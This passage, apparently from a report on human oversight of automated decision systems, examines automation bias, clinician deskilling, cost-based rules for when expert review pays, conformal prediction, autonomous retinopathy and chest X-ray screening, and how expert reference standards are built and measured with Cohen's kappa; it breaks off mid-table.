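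Given what participants had been told, this was quite reasonable. Take the person who is right 75% of the time and has mistakes unrelated to the system's. If the system really is 96% accurate, then among all cases:

- the system is right and the person wrong in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24%
- the person is right and the system wrong in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3%

When the reviewer and the system disagree, the odds are eight to one that the system is right, so the reviewer should defer. If the system's accuracy has dropped to 50%, the same calculation gives odds of three to one that the reviewer is right. Whether to defer therefore depends on the system's current accuracy, which reviewers can hardly know if they never learn the right answers.

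This may also be why judging first did not help. Reviewers who judge first have an independent opinion, but no reason to trust it over the output of a system with a better reputation.

### Losing the skill to check

Over months or years, relying on a protocol might leave a reviewer less able to do the task without it. The main direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect adenomas. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez gives the figures:

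- before: adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%)
- after: adenomas in 145 of 648 procedures (22.4%)

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors. But Sánchez objects that a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out seasonal variation, an existing downward trend or a change in the patients. For instance, if the centres began using AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, detection among the rest would fall even if the doctors' skill had not changed. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

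The AI might still be worth having. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Alessandro Repici and colleagues, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has it available could find more adenomas even if its doctors became worse at finding them without it.

Loss of skill matters more when the institution relies on those doctors to catch the AI's mistakes. It also undermines the no-harm test, which uses doctors' unaided performance as its benchmark. If that performance got worse, a doctor and AI together could keep passing even as their combined accuracy fell. Sánchez proposes regular audits of doctors working without AI, which would reveal the decline if the hospital compared the results with a baseline from before it introduced the AI. Schlicker and colleagues think making doctors judge first might help preserve their skills, though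 their experiment did not test this. Preserving skills would be a reason to do it even if it does not help doctors catch errors.

### Explanations, feedback and warnings

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its output so that reviewers can spot bad reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper about AI second opinions, summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect. The paper also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

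Explanations may work better when people can find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis. Only ten had conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, which left people little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

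| Conditions | Pair compared with the better of human or AI (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Only explanations without feedback had a clear effect, which was negative. The positive figures are compatible with no benefit. None of the studies randomly varied whether people received feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues allowed for a range of study characteristics one at a time, but an experiment that randomly assigned feedback would be worthwhile. Even if feedback works, many reviewers could not get it as quickly as laboratory participants do, because a patient's true diagnosis may not be known for months.

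The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a second randomised trial by the group behind the ChatGPT experiment. The design was similar, with 72 AI-trained physicians, six written cases and planted errors in three of them, but the suggestions came from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw two kinds of warning. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average assessment of three language models from different families.

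The physicians with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Since they received both kinds of warning together, the trial doesn't show which one helped. The case-specific rating seems more promising because reviewers can use it to decide which answers to check closely. A general accuracy figure doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and judging first takes more effort on every case, including the many where the protocol is right.

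The traffic light shows some of the disagreement between good models that a single output hides. It may work less well on errors that researchers did not plant. Other models can easily reject a deliberately wrong diagnosis, but models that have learned from similar texts may share a natural mistake and give it a green light. A reviewer would then have even more reason to accept it, much as physicians did when a citation appeared to support CORA's wrong answer. The trial also doesn't settle either test of successful review, because it had no unaided group, and an average score over six cases doesn't show how many of the three errors the physicians caught.

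### From planted errors to daily practice

An experiment with planted errors estimates what share of errors reviewers catch. The number they would miss in practice also depends on how often the protocol is wrong. If it is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases and reviewers catch about 45% of its errors, as the very experienced mammogram readers did, they miss about 55 of the 100 errors. At the experiment's error rate of 12 wrong suggestions in 40, they would miss about 1,650 of 3,000.

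This calculation assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are. If reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare, 55 is too low. It may also be too high, since doctors in a clinic can examine the patient, ask questions and order another test, while participants in the heart-sound experiment had only a recording, a picture of it and a few facts about the patient. However, interruptions and time pressure in clinics could lower the catch rate. Participants may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because nobody's health depended on their answers in these laboratory studies.

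Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Researchers choose errors that an expert could recognise, while a protocol's own mistakes may cluster in difficult cases where the reviewer is likely to be wrong too. In the skin-disease study, where CORA's errors were natural, physicians were wrong at first in 48% of the cases CORA got wrong, compared with 27% of those it got right. In the 44 cases where CORA and the physician's first answer were both wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer.

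## Which cases need an expert, and when can review be reduced?

An institution that sends every output to an expert pays for many reviews that change nothing and some that introduce a mistake. To choose a smaller set of cases for review, it can start by comparing the expected loss from reviewing a case with the expected loss from letting the protocol decide.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a case is a true case of whatever the protocol looks for, such as cancer or fraud. Suppose that missing a true case costs 100, a false alarm costs 10 and a review costs 2, in any unit. The expert's decision is final, and the expert misses 10% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The expected costs are:

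- clearing the case automatically: 100*p*
- flagging it automatically: 10(1 − *p*)
- sending it to the expert: 2 + 0.10 × 100*p* + 0.05 × 10(1 − *p*) = 2.5 + 9.5*p*

Without an expert, the institution should clear cases with *p* below about 9% and flag those above it, because the expected losses from clearing, 100*p*, and flagging, 10(1 − *p*), are equal at *p* = 1/11. Expert review has a lower expected loss than clearing when *p* is above about 2.8%, and a lower one than flagging when *p* is below about 38.5%, so the institution should use it between those values. Review helps most at about 9%, where it reduces the expected loss from about 9.1 to about 3.4.

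In the screening example, a flagged person had a 27% chance of having the condition and an unflagged person about 0.2%. At these costs, experts should review only the flagged cases, as many institutions already do. But the band shifts considerably when the assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Review pays when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% and 38.5% |
| Expert misses 30% and wrongly flags 15% | 4.9% and 16.9% |
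| A review costs 6 | 7.2% and 17.9% |
| A missed case costs 1,000 | 0.28% and 6.8% |
| A missed case costs 10 and a false alarm 100 | 50% and 96.9% |

Worse reviewers narrow the band from both ends. A reviewer who approves every output adds 2 to the cost of each case and prevents no errors, so review is never worthwhile.

The band also narrows when review time is scarce. If a team can review only some of the cases in the band, each review takes time from another case, so its real cost is more than 2. The team should start with cases near 9%, where a review saves about 5.6, before moving to those at 20% (3.6) or 30% (1.7). Once a review costs more than about 7.7, no case is worth reviewing.

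When a missed case costs 1,000, the band moves down and its upper limit falls to 6.8%. Above that, the expert's occasional wrong dismissals cost so much that acting on every flag is better. This would suit a follow-up scan for a dangerous cancer.

In the last row, a false alarm is worse than a missed case, as it would be for an accusation of fraud. The institution should drop cases below 50% and have an expert examine those between 50% and 97%. At the reversal rates reported in Michigan, the average MiDAS accusation fell within or below that range, so if errors are weighted this way, the agency should not have made it automatically.

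### Why the probability is not enough

The cost rule depends on *p* being correct. If a protocol displays 2% for people whose true rate is 4%, it will clear cases that need review. Anything that upsets calibration, such as a move to a new population, can cause this error.

The rule also assumes the expert is equally good at all cases. Suppose the protocol gives two patients a 10% chance of cancer each. One has a blurred scan, and an expert could order a clearer one. The other has a clear scan showing a kind of shadow that turns out to be cancer one time in ten, and no one can tell from the scan which shadows are cancer. A review may settle the blurred case but will probably add nothing to the clear one. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information would remove it and aleatoric if not. A single probability doesn't show how much of each kind is present.

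Experts may also be less accurate on the same cases as the protocol, as physicians were in the skin-disease study. If this is common, experts will be least accurate on the cases they receive under a confidence rule.

### Abstaining below a confidence threshold

Under the simplest rule, the protocol decides a case only when its confidence reaches a set minimum, and passes all other cases to an expert. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides. Raising the minimum lowers both coverage and the error rate among automatic decisions. The following invented figures are for 1,000 yes-or-no cases, with an expert who is wrong in 10% of the cases they receive.

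| Minimum confidence | Decided automatically | Automatic errors | Sent to expert | Expert errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| 70% | 800 | 50 (6%) | 200 | 20 | 70 |
| 90% | 500 | 8 (2%) | 500 | 50 | 58 |
| 99% | 200 | 1 (0.5%) | 800 | 80 | 81 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the last row as 99.5% accurate, but the institution would make more mistakes in total than at a threshold of 70% or 90%, because the expert would review hundreds of cases that the protocol handles better. Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% requires 300 more reviews to avoid 12 errors, while the first 200 reviews avoided 60. The protocol gets 80 of those first 200 cases wrong, so reviewing them reduces errors only if the expert is wrong on less than 40% of them.

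A confidence threshold also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A protocol that gives a patient a 5% chance of cancer is 95% confident that there is no cancer, so a 90% threshold would clear the patient without review. Under the original costs above, clearing this patient costs 5, while a review costs about 3. The same threshold would send a patient with a 60% chance of cancer to an expert, although a review costs 8.2 and flagging the patient automatically costs only 4.

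### Learning when to defer

An institution can estimate whether an expert or the protocol is more likely to be right about a case, rather than looking only at the protocol's confidence. Suppose a protocol is 80% confident about two X-rays, one with a possible fracture and one with a possible early infection. In past cases like these, the hospital's radiologists were right 95% of the time about fractures and 75% of the time about infections. A confidence threshold would send both X-rays to a radiologist or neither. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, a better rule would send only the possible fracture to a radiologist and let the protocol decide the possible infection.

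Learning to defer means training a protocol to decide which cases to hand to a person. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed training the protocol to account for that person's strengths and weaknesses. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag's 2020 method jointly trains a classifier that gives answers and a rejector that decides whether to hand a case over. Training can then focus on the classifier's accuracy on the cases it will keep, since its mistakes on the others no longer matter.

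The main difficulty is getting data on what the experts decided in many earlier cases and what the right answers were. If the experts had already seen the protocol's output, developers cannot tell from the records how well they judge alone. There will always be few records of rare kinds of case, where a handover may matter most. The rule may also stop working when the experts change.

### Asking about part of a case

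Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide cases into parts and ask which parts a person should judge. They apply the method to peer review, where a language model scores a scientific paper on ten aspects, such as novelty, clarity and the rigour of its evidence, and a human scores only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one aspect is:

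(relevance to the outcome)² × (variation in human scores that the AI scores do not explain)

The second factor is how much a person's judgment would add to the AI score, rather than how far apart the human and AI scores are. If the AI always scores clarity 0.2 too high, subtracting 0.2 corrects the score, so there is no need to ask a person. But if it gives nearly every paper 0.8 for rigour while human scores range from 0.2 to 0.9, the AI score is almost useless and a person's judgment could add a lot. Even then, asking for it would be worthwhile only if rigour had some bearing on the outcome.

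The researchers tested the method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by predicting each paper's average reviewer score. Predictions using human judgments on three well-chosen aspects were almost as accurate as those using human judgments on all ten. Choosing aspects by their importance alone, or by how far human and AI judgments differed, worked substantially worse.

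However, a language model extracted the human judgments from finished reviews, and nobody asked reviewers about three aspects. The extracted judgments were probably better predictors than fresh answers would be. The best rule also chose the same aspects for every paper, so in this test it worked more like a shorter review form than a way of finding difficult papers. A shorter form could still be useful. For example, a welfare office might find that officials add a lot by checking dates of employment and very little by checking addresses.

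### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a protocol's answer into a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. Suppose a hospital has a model that gives each possible diagnosis a probability, and 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known. To get sets that are right 90% of the time, it does the following:

1. For each past patient, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
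2. Rank the patients from the highest of these probabilities to the lowest, and note the 90th. Say it is 15%.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

A patient with probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot gets a set of two possible diagnoses, pneumonia and heart failure. A patient with a 92% probability of pneumonia gets a set containing only pneumonia. The hospital could accept the diagnosis when the set contains just one and send the other cases to a doctor.

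Even a poor model satisfies the guarantee, but it does so by producing long lists of diagnoses. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, they are equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 (ignoring ties). They therefore have a 90% chance of ranking in the top 90, in which case the list includes the correct diagnosis.

The 90% is an average over patients, though, and does not apply to each one. If the sets were right for 95% of the 900 patients in a common group and 45% of the 100 in a rare one, the overall rate would still be 90%. A hospital can calibrate separately for each group if it has enough past cases from each. Without further assumptions, no method can make a useful guarantee for every individual, for much the same reason that no single group gives a person's true risk.

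The 90% guarantee also doesn't apply to the cases that skip review. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no cases, where 400 get a set containing both answers and 600 get a single answer. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted errors fall among the 600. One in six automatic decisions would then be wrong, even though the method kept its guarantee. An institution that uses conformal sets to decide which cases need review should therefore measure the error rate among single answers directly.

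### Detecting unfamiliar cases

All these methods can fail on a case unlike those the protocol learned from. A model trained to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy" will split 100% of the probability between those two answers even when given a picture of a knee, and it may give one of them a very high probability.

A separate check can measure how far a new case is from the training data and send it to an expert if it is further away than, say, 99% of past cases. For the 75-year-old offender scored by a tool built on people aged 20 to 50, a simple age limit would be enough. Images need a more complex measure of distance. With a 99% threshold, the check will also send about one ordinary case in 100 to an expert. It will miss cases that resemble the training data but in which the same facts predict a different outcome, such as a rural defendant whose recorded facts match those of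 many city dwellers.

Sometimes the whole stream of cases changes. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on past images from five NHS screening services, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new images differed so much from the earlier ones that the AI's threshold had to be recalibrated. Checking cases individually could have missed the problem, because no single image had to look unusual.

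Evidence on how well such checks work in daily use is limited. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for supervising models in operation, including detectors for outliers and gradual change. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer evaluated one under realistic conditions.

### Reasons for review that do not depend on confidence

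Some cases should go to an expert however confident the protocol is:

- The harm would be irreversible, as when a family loses its home. An institution could handle this by putting a very high cost in the formula, but estimates of such costs are rough, and a small error in *p* then matters a lot. Requiring review is simpler.
- Important data are missing or contradictory. Many protocols fill a gap with a typical value and carry on, and their displayed confidence may not reflect the guess.
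- The case is outside the protocol's intended use. The FDA authorised the first autonomous eye-screening system for adults of 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. A clear result for someone who already has the disease should not end the matter.
- Someone contests the result. The person affected may have evidence the protocol lacks, as many people with payslips did under Robodebt.
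- The case falls in a random sample of those that would otherwise get no review.

A disagreement between the protocol and an expert is also a contested result, and how an institution settles it matters. In the GEMINI study of British breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they cleared a woman but the AI flagged her, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The study used the AI to find possible mistakes by the radiologists, and the senior readers decided whether they were mistakes.

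Acting on every disagreement without that extra reading can lead to unnecessary recalls. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes a simulation on 17,884 German mammograms in which women were recalled if either the AI or a single radiologist flagged them. This approach detected as many cancers as the usual two radiologists but recalled up to 25% of women instead of 13%.

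Random sampling is the only one of these triggers that can find confident errors nobody has complained about. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are, which a review of doubtful cases cannot. But it finds few errors when they are rare. In the screening example, 20 of the 9,330 unflagged people had the condition. A random sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average, and about a third of the time it would contain none. If the protocol began missing 2% of the people it cleared, the same sample would contain about ten, which would be hard for an expert to overlook. Random review is therefore useful for detecting that a protocol has gone badly wrong, but not for finding the few people a good protocol misses.

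### Less reading of mammograms

The MASAI trial provides some of the strongest evidence that an institution can safely reduce expert review. It compared AI-supported breast screening with the usual two readings in about 106,000 Swedish women. In the AI-supported procedure, as Sossavi and colleagues describe it, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists had to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false positive.

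*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about nine in ten mammograms needed only one reader. That averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% the trial recorded.

The main worry was that a single reader would miss more cancers. The trial measured this by counting interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

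The 12% reduction in interval cancers that the university reports could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, and the researchers decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result narrowly met that standard. Sánchez reports that screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, with no loss of specificity.

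A radiologist still read every image in MASAI, so the trial supports reducing review but not eliminating it. MASAI also introduced the software's marks at the same time as it reduced the number of readers. The marks may have made radiologists better at spotting cancer, which could have hidden a loss from having only one reader. Germany's PRAIM study was larger, with 463,094 women, and also found more cancers with AI (6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it), but it was not randomised.

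Whether the one remaining reading is worth its cost depends on the risk of cancer and on how much a missed cancer costs relative to a reading. The AI group had about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. Even if all the women with cancer had scored 1 to 9, the average risk at those scores would have been below 1%. If a missed cancer costs 50 times as much as a reading, as in the original example, the cost rule would leave those mammograms unread. If it costs 500 times as much, a reading is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.28%, so the answer depends on how many cancers there were at each score.

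Sossavi and colleagues include several studies in which software cleared the lowest-risk mammograms with no reader at all. All of these were simulations on past images:

| Simulation | Mammograms | Cancers found per 1,000, usual reading | Cancers found per 1,000, with some unread | Recalls, usual reading | Recalls, with some unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (Dahlblom) | 14,772 | 8.60 | 8.19 | 3.60% | 2.81% |
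| Denmark (Lauritzen) | 114,421 | 6.91 | 6.81 | 2.53% | 2.06% |

In the Swedish simulation, which used three-dimensional mammograms and left about half of them unread, roughly six fewer cancers were found, with about 20 fewer recalls for each cancer missed. In the Danish simulation, which also recalled the highest-risk women automatically, about 11 fewer cancers were found, with nearly 50 fewer recalls for each one missed. Some programmes might accept either tradeoff. But these radiologists had read the usual mix of mammograms. They might behave differently if software had already removed half of the normal ones, for instance by recalling more women or paying closer attention.

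### Eye screening with no expert reading

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, reduces expert review further than MASAI did. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and software decides on the spot whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist, before any doctor has looked at the photographs.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the first such system, IDx-DR, which Abràmoff's company developed. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after about four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional images and a separate scan of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading centre graded them, so the experts had much better evidence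 than the software.

Of the 819 people whose results the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (target 85%) and its specificity was 90.7% (target 82.5%). The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity may be below the target. But the software detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, which suggests that most of the cases it missed were less urgent.

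Ophthalmologists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly detected between 33% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so for many of them the software does not replace an examination.

The system gave no result for 33 people because their photographs were too poor. Ten of them had the disease, a slightly higher share than among everyone else. Withholding a result protected these people only if someone then examined them. A clinic that treated "insufficient image quality" as a negative result would have missed all ten.

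The system also tested for only one disease. Six people with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, got a clear result, as did 13 with possible early signs of macular degeneration. An ophthalmologist might have noticed these signs. Patients who get a clear result need to know that it doesn't rule out other eye diseases.

A newer system, AEYE-DS, needs one photograph of each eye. If the quality is too low, the operator can try three times, then three more after giving drops to widen the pupils. If those attempts also fail, the system gives no diagnosis. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report sensitivity of 92% or 93% and specificity of 89% to 94% in three studies. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer, and the second study re-examined people from the first with a different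 camera, so the three results are not independent. In the first study, 12.3% of people had the disease and 60% of flags were correct. The other 40% of flagged patients would have had an unnecessary specialist appointment, but not unnecessary treatment.

Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports three FDA-authorised systems in 2026. American clinics have had a billing code for this kind of screening since 2021, yet *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis of 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients received it. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of IDx-DR unusually accepts liability by contract and reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its system. The evidence from trials is therefore much stronger than that from routine use.

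Performance can be worse outside the trials. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* compared a different AI system with human graders on 686 eyes at a community health centre in Moga, India. The graders found 50 of the images too poor to assess, often because of cataracts. The AI was supposed to reject such images but rejected only four. Its sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 78.9%.

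### Reporting normal chest X-rays

Software that reports normal chest X-rays issues a report on its own only when it rates an X-ray as very likely to be normal. It sends all the others to a radiologist.

Louis Plesner and colleagues tested this idea in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023). They ran the software on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, using the judgment of specialist chest radiologists as the reference standard. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, which would have reduced the number of X-rays radiologists had to read by only about 8%.

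The software would have issued 120 correct normal reports and ten for X-rays that were abnormal, so about one automatic report in 13 would have been wrong. This happened despite the 99.1% sensitivity because most of these patients had something abnormal. However, the radiologists' original reports had missed a far larger share of the abnormalities, and only one of the software's ten misses was critical. A hospital with healthier patients would get more correct normal reports for each wrong one. The test was retrospective, so it doesn't show what happens to patients when nobody reads their X-ray.

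### Conditions for working without an expert

Each eye-screening system looks for one disease, at one level of severity, in one kind of photograph. To call a chest X-ray normal, software has to rule out every abnormality that matters, including rare ones with few examples in the training data. This broader task may partly explain why the chest X-ray software had to be so cautious and could clear so few X-rays.

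Researchers also compared the systems with a strong reference standard. In eye screening, this standard came from experts who had better images than the software. In the AEYE-DS studies, the experts also did not know the software's answers. Without such a standard, an institution cannot know the error rate of the decisions it plans to stop reviewing.

The systems reject poor inputs, and someone has to handle the rejected cases. EyeArt, another eye-screening system, reports both eyes as ungradable if one image fails. Researchers in Oslo avoided this by uploading the same images for both eyes, according to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*. This was reasonable in a pilot study, but a busy clinic that did it routinely would be removing a safeguard.

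Experts review positive results, and the software never starts treatment, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment or expert reading. The remaining danger is a missed case. If the disease progresses slowly, as retinopathy usually does, routine screening gives another chance to detect it at the next visit. A patient whose collapsed lung is missed on a chest X-ray may not get that chance.

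Few protocols outside medicine meet these conditions. MiDAS judged whether people had lied, a broad question that is hard to check against a reference standard, and it acted on its positive findings instead of referring them for review. WISeR comes closer to meeting the referral condition, because software can approve requests alone but a clinician must confirm each refusal. But it covers 13 services, and experts looking at the same record may disagree far more about whether a spinal injection is necessary than about whether a retina is bleeding.

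## How is expert judgement turned into a standard to test against?

Evaluators have to ask experts whether refusing a spinal injection was right, because no later event shows whether the injection was necessary. If the patient recovers without it, the request may still have been reasonable, and if the pain continues, the injection might not have helped.

Other decisions have an outcome to check against, such as a biopsy result, a later illness or the result of an appeal. An outcome is usually the better standard, but often only some cases have one. Doctors take biopsies from patients who already have suspicious signs, and in Michigan only people who appealed got an appeal result.

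Outcomes can also involve a good deal of opinion. An appeal result is a tribunal's judgment, and a biopsy result depends on a pathologist's interpretation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were concordant 75.3% of the time, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline abnormality. Pathologists who saw the same atypia case twice gave the same reading 53% of the time.

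### Building the standard

An institution that has to rely on expert opinion can collect it in seven steps:

1. Choose experts who could decide the case without the protocol.
2. Give them the full case, including relevant facts that emerged later.
3. Hide the protocol's output.
4. Have each expert answer alone and record how certain they are.
5. Measure how often they agree.
6. Settle disputes by a rule chosen in advance, such as a vote, a meeting or an extra expert.
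7. Keep the original answers as well as the final one.

Researchers often do much less than this, or at least report less. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 medical studies. Of the 63 that gave the size of their panel, 29 used two experts, which leaves no majority when they disagree. Only 29 of the 81 explained how they handled disagreements, and 67 left out information needed to repeat the method.

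Hiding the output prevents incorporation bias, in which the test under evaluation helps to set the answer it is judged against and so looks more accurate than it is. But if the test contains real information, hiding it can make the experts' answers worse. One solution, used in two of the 81 studies, is staged unblinding, where the panel decides without the result and then decides again after seeing it. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, instead withheld the results of the tests under evaluation except for one that clinics already used routinely. It also had both of its three-person panels diagnose the same 20 patients, to see whether they agreed.

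Experts should answer alone at first because a senior or confident colleague can sway a group. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three doctors labelled each patient without seeing one another's labels or the result of the new blood test, and the majority decided the final label. Discussion afterwards can still help, because someone may point out a fact the others missed.

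Expert panels can't always settle a case. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* describes a panel that recorded a case as "indeterminate" when its members reached no majority. Recording the disagreement is more honest than forcing an answer, but evaluators shouldn't leave such cases out without saying so. Suppose a protocol is right in 90% of 80 clear cases and 60% of 20 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 84% across all 100 cases, but 90% if evaluators leave out the disputed ones.

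### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts judge 100 cases. They agree on 10 positives and 80 negatives, and split the other 10 evenly.

| | Expert B: positive | Expert B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: positive | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Expert A: negative | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of cases, but much of this could happen by chance, because both call most cases negative. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

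κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each expert assigned 15 positives at random, they would both say "positive" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of cases and both say "negative" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%:

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here the experts achieved about 61% of the possible improvement over chance. The table shows that they agreed on only half of the 20 cases that at least one of them called positive.

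Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If the experts had agreed on 45 positives and 45 negatives and again split the other 10 evenly, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports this effect. When physicians marked most of a model's answers wrong, their raw agreement was high but their kappa was lower. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table.

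A low kappa is a sign that the standard is unreliable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a kappa of 0.28 for major depression in field trials of a psychiatric diagnostic manual. A high kappa is less informative, since two experts who learned the same mistake will agree when they make it.

### How an imperfect standard distorts the results

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a condition, and experts identify it with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. They correctly label 90 of the 100 true cases and wrongly label 45 of the other 900. Now test a perfect protocol against their labels:

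| | Experts say condition | Experts say no condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol flags | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Protocol clears | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The protocol flags only 90 of the experts' 135 positives, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%. Its apparent specificity is much higher, at 99% (855 of 865). Labelling errors mostly reduce apparent sensitivity because the condition is rare, so even a small rate of wrong positive labels adds many false cases to the standard.

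A protocol that copied every one of the experts' mistakes would score 100% on both measures. This is a serious problem for a model trained on the same kind of expert labels used to test it, because it scores higher for reproducing the experts' errors than for correcting them.

### Panels, follow-up and an unobserved truth

If a panel of three experts with the same accuracy decides by majority vote, and their mistakes are independent, the panel has 97.2% sensitivity and 99.3% specificity. This raises the perfect protocol's apparent sensitivity from 67% to 94%. If all three experts make the same mistakes, the apparent sensitivity stays at 67%. Adding experts with different training may therefore help more than adding experts from the same department.

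Sending a panel only the cases where the protocol and the original expert disagree saves time, but the protocol's measured accuracy can then only stay the same or rise. The panel may find that the protocol was right in some of these cases, but it never sees the cases where the protocol and the expert agreed on a wrong answer. Adding a random sample of agreed cases would expose some of those shared errors.

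Following patients over time can also help show which diagnosis was right. *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of fainting, accepted a diagnosis if the treating doctor, a research doctor and a one-year follow-up all supported it. Three specialists reviewed the remaining cases. This concentrates the specialists' time on doubtful cases, but a mistake that passed all three checks would go unnoticed. Bertens and colleagues warn that follow-up data are often incomplete and that patients get different tests during follow-up.

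Latent class analysis treats the truth as unobserved and estimates it from the pattern of answers. Suppose three experts, with the accuracy given above, judge the 1,000 people separately. On average they would produce these votes:

| Experts saying "condition" | People | Of whom truly have it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 73 |
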